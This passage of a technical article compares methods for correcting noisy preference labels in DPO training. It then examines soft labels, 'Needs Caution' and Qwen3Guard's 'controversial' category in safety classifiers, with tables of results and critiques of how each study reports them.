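| 0 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 | +0.50 | −0.22 |
| −0.5 | −2 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.62 | −0.22 |

PLC-DPO does reverse a pair's push, as the last two rows show, but it measures each margin against the average. In the third row, the model has no preference between the two responses, yet the method treats the label as probably wrong because most other margins are higher. About half of the pairs in any dataset have a below-average margin, so the amount of flipping can't depend on the error rate alone. In one test, Cho and colleagues found that flip was the leading state for 26% of pairs when they flipped 5% of the labels, and for 50% when they flipped 30%.

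The tie state, by contrast, rarely has much weight. On MultiPref, its average weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs that divided annotators and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The weight rises in the expected order, but the differences are far too small to identify contested pairs. They are small because the margin is used as evidence, and a model often has a confident preference on pairs that divide people.

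### The results over 57 settings

Each of the 57 settings combines a training dataset, a base model of 7 or 8 billion parameters and a set of test prompts. The scores are win rates against plain DPO trained on the same data, so 50 means no improvement.

| Training data | Settings | rDPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 45.4 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 74.3 |
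| Nectar | 14 | 49.2 | 34.6 | 50.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 48.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| All | 57 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 60.5 |

PLC-DPO has the best average, 60.5 against 55.5 for the next method. But the 57 settings come from only ten training runs per method, so they are much less independent than 57 separate runs would be. The lead also varies by dataset. On UltraFeedback, ROPO was about as good. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which are cleaner, PLC-DPO neither helped nor hurt compared with plain DPO. RE-PO averaged 49.2, slightly below plain DPO, although its developers had reported gains.

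The second-placed method may not be robust DPO. Cho and colleagues cite Chowdhury's paper when they review earlier work on noisy labels, but for the "rDPO" baseline in their experiments they cite a 2024 paper by Park and others on separating length from quality in DPO. Park's method penalizes long answers and makes no assumption about flipped labels. If the second citation is correct, the experiments don't test robust DPO. Either way, the baseline placed second because of its result on HH-Golden, since it averaged below 50 on the other three datasets.

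When labels were flipped at random, PLC-DPO's advantage over plain DPO grew. On Nectar, its average over three test sets rose from 50.0 with the original labels to 72.3 with 30% flipped. At the same flip rate, ROPO reached 69.3 on Nectar and was within a point of PLC-DPO on ORPO-mix. Either method would therefore help a developer with very noisy data, but ROPO is risky when the data might be clean, because it scored only 25.9 with the original Nectar labels.

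Adding ties gave similar results. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of responses that had equal scores, in random order. PLC-DPO's win rate over plain DPO rose from 58.3 with no added ties to 68.5 at the 30% level, while RE-PO's rose from 46.8 to 51.6. The tie state seems to have contributed little. When a model trained on the original data scored these pairs, the average tie weight was 0.084 for ordinary pairs and 0.094 for the added ties, while the flip weight rose more, from 0.127 to 0.194. A mixture of clean and flip is equivalent to a soft label with a target of $q_{\text{clean}}/(q_{\text{clean}}+q_{\text{flip}})$, so the method can weaken a doubtful preference without labeling it a tie.

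The ablation, in which the team removed one part at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training, agrees with this.

| Version | Average win rate over plain DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.97 |
| Without ties | 57.56 |
| Without standardizing the margin | 57.52 |
| Reweighting alone, with no flips or ties | 53.42 |
| Without flips | 51.62 |
| Without warm-up and gating | 48.93 |

Flipping and the cautious start matter most. The 1.4 points for ties could be chance, since the full method's scores had standard deviations of 1.5 to 7 points across three runs of a larger experiment. The averages cover only the four test sets on which the full method showed the clearest trend. They leave out MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and HH-RLHF, on which this small model lost to plain DPO with scores of 42.5 and 45.8. On MT-Bench, a 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1 with PLC-DPO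 and 61.3 with ROPO, while a 7-billion-parameter model did best with PLC-DPO, at 59.4. These scores are rough because MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, but they are consistent with the team's view that larger models supply more reliable margins, though no model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters.

The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 judged nearly all of these comparisons. As a check, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the win rate against plain DPO was 56.75% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO. On the 80 Vicuna benchmark prompts, it was 61.25% for PLC-DPO and 55% for ROPO. PLC-DPO therefore still beats plain DPO with a different judge, but its advantage over ROPO is uncertain.

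### When a model confirms its own errors

PLC-DPO uses the model being trained to decide which labels that model should learn from. Suppose the model has learned to favour long answers by the end of the warm-up, and an annotator correctly preferred a short one. The pair has a low margin, so the method flips it and trains the model to favour the long answer. The margin falls further, and flipping looks even more justified at the next pass. RE-PO risks a milder form of this *self-confirmation*, since it would ignore the correct label rather than reverse it. Cao and colleagues concede that their method might fail if the starting model were badly misaligned.

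Cho and colleagues reply that several parts of the method limit the problem. The DPO margin compares the model with a frozen reference, and the warm-up and gate hold back early corrections. The first 20% of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. They also block gradients through the state weights so that the model can't reduce its loss within a step by changing a pair's state. Blocking these gradients does not stop the cycle from one step to the next, because every update changes the margins that determine the next weights.

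In their tests with 20% of labels flipped, the flip weight separated flipped from unflipped pairs with an AUROC of 0.731. Lengthening the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the AUROC, to 0.734, but raised the average win rate from 71.0 to 73.6. A longer warm-up should have improved detection noticeably if early errors were reinforcing themselves.

Another of their tests, on what they call hard-pair corruption, gave much worse results. The AUROC was 0.293 with 5% of labels flipped, 0.368 with 10% and 0.493 with 20%. It exceeded 0.5, the level of random guessing, only with 30% flipped (0.592). At the 5% rate, the average flip weight was 0.07 for flipped pairs and 0.28 for untouched pairs, so the method mostly corrected the wrong ones. They point out that some untouched pairs contain natural errors, which would lower the AUROC. That can't easily explain why the deliberately flipped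 pairs got so little flip weight, and the result fits the finding in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that the corrections were no better than chance.

As outside confirmation, the team reports that on 8,000 clean pairs, the flip weight predicted where an "independent" reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUROC of 0.779. That model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was independent of the training but also served as the main judge in the evaluation. The result means that PLC-DPO tends to reverse labels that the judge disagrees with, which would raise its win rates whether or not the annotators were wrong. A fairer test would have people re-examine a sample of pairs with high flip weights without seeing the original labels.

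### Why soft flipping can work where one-off flipping failed

In PrefCleanBench, flipping suspect pairs before training usually did worse than removing them, yet flipping was the most valuable of PLC-DPO's three actions. One likely reason is that PLC-DPO can adjust the strength of the correction to the evidence. In the Fudan group's data, reversed labels were common among the most negative pairs but made up less than half of those near zero. A one-off flip of both groups therefore introduces more errors in the second than it fixes, and the model trains on those errors at full strength. A soft flip can reverse the first group and give the second a target close to one half, so that a mistake has little effect.

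PLC-DPO recomputes its weights each time it processes a pair, which should also help, because a label that looked wrong early on can regain its influence as the model improves. A detector that runs once before training leaves its mistakes in the dataset for every later step. In the ablation, corrections without the warm-up and gate left the model slightly worse than plain DPO, which supports the need to restrain them.

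The two experiments also differ in how the models were trained before the preference step. PrefCleanBench first trained each model to reproduce the chosen responses, so every wrong flip gave it a bad answer to imitate. PLC-DPO started from models that had already learned to answer from other data, and changed only the preference step. Nobody has yet compared a one-off flip with a soft flip on the same pairs from the same starting model, so we don't know how much of the benefit comes from softness.

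The case for PLC-DPO is even weaker for ambiguous pairs. If a minority of annotators consistently prefers short answers, their choices produce low margins, and PLC-DPO will tend to partially reverse them again and again. A developer with several votes per pair can avoid this by using the votes as soft labels, which keeps the minority's share in the training target regardless of what the model learns to prefer.

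## Soft labels and a middle category in safety classifiers

Annotators' votes can also serve as soft labels for a safety classifier. The classifier's scores matter more directly, because the operator compares each one with a threshold to decide which texts to block.

### A threshold of one in eleven

If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold falls from 0.2 in the earlier four-to-one example to 1/11, or about 0.09. The operator then needs to distinguish between scores such as 0.05 and 0.20, which is harder if the classifier pushes every score towards 0 or 1.

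Take the invented jokes about a regional accent, to which 20% of readers object. If 1,000 such jokes each reach one reader, allowing them all costs 200 × 10 = 2,000 and blocking them all costs 800. A classifier trained on every vote scores the jokes at 0.20, so the operator blocks them. A classifier trained on the majority of five votes scores them at 0.06, so the operator lets them through. (Discarding the contested jokes would bring the score down to almost 0.)

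In principle, the operator could lower the second classifier's threshold to compensate. When one reader in eleven objects to a text, the chance that at least three of five annotators will call it harmful is 0.65%, so the right threshold would be 0.0065. But small training errors can easily move a score across a threshold that low, and the developer needs the individual votes to work out what the threshold should be.

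A low threshold also makes annotators' slips matter more. If annotators click the wrong label 10% of the time, a recipe that nobody objects to gets an average soft label of 0.10, and the operator blocks it. At a slip rate of 5%, it scores 0.05 and passes. A developer who plans to use a low threshold should therefore estimate the slip rate from repeated labels and correct the vote shares, as Gordon and colleagues did for toxicity votes.

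### Training on vote shares

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained two small classifiers for Polish text on annotators' vote shares. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 chatbot prompts and social media posts. The classifiers score each text separately for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. If 66% of annotators called a text hateful, the training target for hate is 0.66. The loss is binary cross-entropy with the vote share in place of 0 or 1, and as with preference pairs, it is lowest when the score equals the share. The team lets the operator choose the threshold.

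To compute F1, Wróbel and colleagues converted the shares back into hard labels. They counted a text as hateful if at least 60% of annotators had called it hateful, but counted a prediction as positive from a score of 0.5. Because of this mismatch, a classifier that predicted the shares perfectly would produce a false positive on a text that 55% of annotators called hateful. This may be one reason why the larger model's recall (83.5%) was higher than its precision (about 75%, calculated from its F1 of 0.791).

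For the larger model, the team found a typical gap of 0.122 between predicted and actual vote shares. Most texts are clear in most categories, so this average mainly reflects easy cases. The vote shares are also rough, because with eight votes, the measured share for a text on which opinion is evenly divided is typically off by 0.18.

Two released versions show the tradeoff in setting a threshold. The first was too sensitive to texts about crime, and the second corrected this. The smaller model went from flagging 1.20% of harmless user prompts to flagging 0.63%, but its recall on 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. If both figures held for the same traffic and a missed harm were ten times as bad as a wrongful block, the first version would do less harm overall whenever more than about 0.4% of prompts were harmful. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold,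 also fell, from 0.974 to 0.959. The scores themselves must therefore have changed, although the team attributes the difference between versions entirely to the threshold.

### Soft labels against hard labels

To find out what soft labels contribute, one has to train the same classifier on both kinds of label. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, did this on three datasets, none of them about safety. They kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it. To compare its predictions with the annotators' votes, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

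$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of annotators who chose class $c$, and $q_c$ is the probability the model gives that class. The divergence is 0 when the two match. If annotators split 60 to 40, a prediction of 70 to 30 has a divergence of 0.02, and a prediction of 99 to 1 has a divergence of 1.18.

| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, hard labels | Divergence, soft labels |
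|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness of messages | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Hard-to-classify photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Accuracy improved clearly on the first dataset, but on the other two any change was within the variation between training runs. The team reports that soft labels lowered the divergence by 32% on average, but the reductions in its results are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The reported figure matches only the reduction on the photographs.

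Some of this reduction follows from the design. The divergence equals the soft-label loss minus a constant, so the model trained on soft labels was trained directly to minimize the test measure. A developer could also lower an overconfident model's divergence by making all its predictions less confident after training.

A better test is whether the model is unsure about the same items that annotators disagree on, because softening every prediction by the same factor would barely affect the result. The correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the annotators' labels rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on the sentence pairs and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs. This is a real improvement, but a correlation of 0.28 still accounts for only about 8% of the variation in annotators' disagreement.

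The evidence for soft labels is weaker on harmful content. In the HateXplain experiment by Muhumuza and colleagues, soft labels left accuracy unchanged and only slightly reduced confidence in wrong answers, though each post's label came from just three votes.

### Soft labels from people or from a model

Several votes per text are expensive, so a developer might use another model's probabilities as soft labels instead. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) compared human votes with model probabilities on images of digits. In one dataset, an image generator blended pairs of digits, and a classifier trained on ordinary handwriting supplied the labels. The team recruited 480 people to label samples of this dataset and of ordinary handwritten digits, with about six people per image. For each image, the participants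 answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

The most common human answer differed from the model's label on about a third of the blended images. The next table shows one small network's results on blended images that people disagreed about.

| Training target | Agreement with the human majority | Divergence from human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 56.3% | 1.61 |
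| Human majority label | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human soft label | 65.1% | 0.48 |

The middle row separates the benefit of human labels from the benefit of soft labels, which other comparisons often combine. Replacing the model's labels with human majority labels raised agreement by 4.4 points, and keeping the full spread of human votes raised it by another 4.4. The soft labels counted an "unsure" vote as half a "yes", but counting it as a full "yes" gave nearly the same results.

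The networks trained on human soft labels were also less confident on images that made people unsure. A second network's confidence correlated with the share of unsure annotators at −0.72 when trained on human soft labels, −0.38 when trained on majority labels and −0.10 when trained on the model's labels. The model's probabilities therefore contained almost no information about which images confused people.

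This is a warning about one way of producing labels, and it may not carry over to safety. The labelling classifier was trained on ordinary digits and then used to label artificial blends. A large language model has at least been trained on many arguments about which jokes are offensive, so its probabilities might match people's doubts more closely. Pavlovic and colleagues caution against extending their results to language.

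### One output per annotator

A soft label records how many people objected but not who they were. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) kept that information by giving a classifier a separate output for each annotator. It used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with at least three labels per post. The outputs shared one language model, but each learned only from the posts its annotator had labelled. The final prediction was the majority vote of the outputs.

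This classifier reached an F1 of 59.5 when tested against majority labels, compared with 57.3 for one trained on majority labels. It took 22 minutes to train, one minute longer than the majority-label classifier. Eighteen separate classifiers took 158 minutes to train and reached an F1 of only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

The new classifier had a higher F1, but its recall was 60.0%, down from 68.8%, while precision rose from 49.5% to 59.0%. Per 100 hateful posts, the majority-label classifier missed 31 and raised 70 false alarms, and the new one missed 40 and raised 42. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted totals are about 380 and 440, so the classifier with the lower F1 does less harm. But an operator who has 18 outputs doesn't have to use their majority. The 10-to-1 weighting gives a threshold of 1/11, or 1.6 of 18 outputs,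 so this operator could block a post when at least two outputs label it hateful, provided that the annotators are typical of the readers.

The spread of the outputs was also a better indicator of which posts people disagree about than the majority-label classifier's own probability. But a simple model trained only to predict disagreement did about equally well, so a developer who only wants to send divisive posts to human reviewers may not need an output per annotator.

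The design needs many labels from each person. On a dataset of emotions with 82 annotators, it did better than majority labels on two of six emotions. After the team removed the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The Bielik Guard volunteers gave only about 40 ratings each, far too few for this design. For large groups of annotators, *Dealing with Disagreements* suggests one output for each cluster of people who label alike.

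### "Needs Caution" and its two readings

A developer can let each annotator state doubt directly instead of inferring it from several votes. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) introduced the "Needs Caution" label in *AEGIS*, the predecessor of Aegis 2.0, so that ambiguous text would not automatically count as unsafe. They told annotators to choose it when they were unsure whether a text was toxic or when the context was insufficient. In the policy text in the classifier's prompt, the label also covers content that is toxic or "goes against social norms". The label therefore mixes missing context, annotator doubt and mild offence. An operator might want to respond to these differently, by asking the user a question, sending the text to a reviewer or allowing it.

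To use "Needs Caution" in a two-class system, the developer has to count it as either safe or unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They trained a *defensive* model to treat the label as unsafe and a *permissive* model to treat it as safe. The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises performance over all thresholds.

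| Test set | F1, defensive | F1, permissive | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |
| AEGIS test set | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

The F1 scores differ by up to 0.09, but the AUPRC values are almost identical. The two models apparently ranked texts about equally well, and the choice of reading mainly moved the threshold for labelling a text unsafe. An operator could probably have obtained both behaviours from one model by changing that threshold. The defensive model flagged all of 100 plainly dangerous prompts and the permissive one flagged 98, so the choice barely affects clear cases.

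For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues trained only the permissive version and left the defensive one for future work. A majority of annotators had chosen "Needs Caution" for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled examples. The team counted these as safe, and they made up 27% of the human-labelled examples in the safe class. Giving them a target of 0.5 instead would keep some of the annotators' doubt in the score, but 0.5 would be a guess, much like the 0.75 for "slightly better" in preference data.

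A middle category also misses disagreement between confident annotators. If two annotators are sure a text is unsafe and a third is sure it is safe, nobody chooses "Needs Caution", and the majority label is "unsafe".

### How Qwen builds its "controversial" label

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, added a middle category to its Qwen3Guard classifiers without asking annotators for one. It defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application is judging it. Such examples were rare in its data, so it generated the labels in these steps:

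1. Collect 1.19 million prompts and responses with safe or unsafe labels. Several Qwen models voted on the unlabelled ones, with a small human-labelled set as a reference.
2. Split the data into two halves, A and B.
3. Train two models on A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one is stricter than the other.
4. Have both models label B. Where they agree, keep their answer. Where they disagree, label the example controversial.
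5. Swap the halves and repeat, so that A also gets new labels.
6. Split the data again, train a larger model (Qwen3-32B) on one part and use it to correct labels in the other. This is the distillation step.

The finished classifier has three possible answers. In strict mode, the operator treats "controversial" as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe.

The description of step 3 contradicts itself. Qwen first reports that doubling the share of safe examples makes a model more permissive, but a few lines later it assigns the extra safe examples to the *strict* model and the extra unsafe ones to the *loose* model. The diagram's caption mentions only "reweighted samples", so it doesn't show which statement is right. The description probably swaps the two mixes, since the first statement fits how classifiers normally behave. A swap wouldn't affect the labels, because an example counts as controversial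 when the two models disagree, whichever one is strict.

A short calculation clarifies what the two models are measuring. Suppose a classifier trained on a balanced set gives a text a probability $p$ of being unsafe. Its odds are then $p/(1-p)$. Multiplying the number of unsafe examples by $r$ ideally multiplies these odds by $r$, and multiplying the safe examples by $r$ divides them by $r$. With a cut at even odds, the two models disagree when

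$$\frac{1}{1+r} \le p < \frac{r}{1+r}$$

For $r = 2$, this covers probabilities from 0.33 to 0.67, and for $r = 10$, from 0.09 to 0.91. In theory, "controversial" therefore marks the middle range of a single calibrated classifier's scores. Strict mode works like a threshold of $1/(1+r)$, so it would suit an operator with a threshold of 1/11 only if $r$ were about 10. Qwen chose the mixes based on performance on validation data, and an operator who uses only the three labels can't move the boundaries afterwards.

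### What the label adds to F1

The next table shows F1 for the 4-billion-parameter version before distillation. The averages in the last two rows are unweighted.

| Benchmark | No middle label | Strict mode | Loose mode | Better mode for each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| AEGIS | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 | 90.9 |
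| Average of all 7 prompt benchmarks | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
| Average of all 7 response benchmarks | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 83.4 |

Neither mode alone beats the classifier without the middle label on prompts. The 3.6-point gain appears only when one picks the better mode for each benchmark after seeing the scores. On responses, strict mode is ahead by about one point, mostly because of one benchmark that includes models' written reasoning.

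For its headline averages, Qwen uses whichever mode scores better on each benchmark, and says so in a note. The finished 8-billion-parameter model averages 90.0 on English prompts this way, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competing model. When the same mode is used on every benchmark, it averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard.

Choosing a mode is reasonable in itself, since an operator knows whether a product needs a strict policy. ToxicChat and the OpenAI data follow more permissive policies than AEGIS, and the middle label moves the classifier in the right direction on all three. The choice matters less for responses. Qwen suggests that benchmarks differ more over prompts because some policies allow a risky question and rely on the model to answer it safely, while others block the question. However, the classifier without the middle label had only one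 operating point. A fair test would also give it two thresholds and choose between them on separate data.

Distillation then raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the mode and on whether the test used prompts or responses. Qwen attributes the gain to removing wrong labels. Some of it could also come from more consistent labels on texts people disagree about, which would make the task easier without making the labels more accurate.

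### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ most in what the operator can adjust and in how many human judgements they need.

| Design | What the operator gets | Human judgements per text | What the label can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, as in Bielik Guard | A score with an adjustable threshold | About eight | The difference between slips and sincere objections |
| "Needs Caution" | Texts that annotators found doubtful, to treat as safe or unsafe | At least three | Firm splits between "safe" and "unsafe" |
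| "Controversial" | A strict and a loose mode | None for the middle label itself | Texts on which the models agree and people don't |

Soft labels for Qwen's 1.19 million examples would require more than nine million human ratings at eight per text. Automatic labels avoid that work, but disagreement between two models may be a poor substitute for disagreement between people. Both of Qwen's models are trained on the same labels, so they share any bias in them, and the earlier vote among models has already removed much of the evidence of disagreement.

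The multilingual results suggest that models can also disagree about texts that are clear to people. On RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic prompts in many languages, switching the 8-billion-parameter model from strict to loose mode lowers F1 by 17 points in English, 45 in Arabic and 12 in Spanish. The model must therefore be labeling many harmful Arabic prompts as controversial. Arabic speakers are unlikely to be that much more divided about harm than Spanish speakers, so the model's predictions are probably less certain in Arabic. The amount of training data can't fully explain this, because there was less of it in Spanish than in Arabic.

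The benchmark results show that the controversial label captures differences between policies, which is close to how Qwen defines it. To test whether it also captures differences between people, a developer could collect ten new votes on each of 2,000 texts, some from the controversial class and some on which the two models agreed. If the votes split much more often in the controversial class, model disagreement would be a usable guide to where people disagree. The test would take 20,000 ratings, a third of the number used for Bielik Guard, and the developer could also use them to calibrate the classifier's scores.
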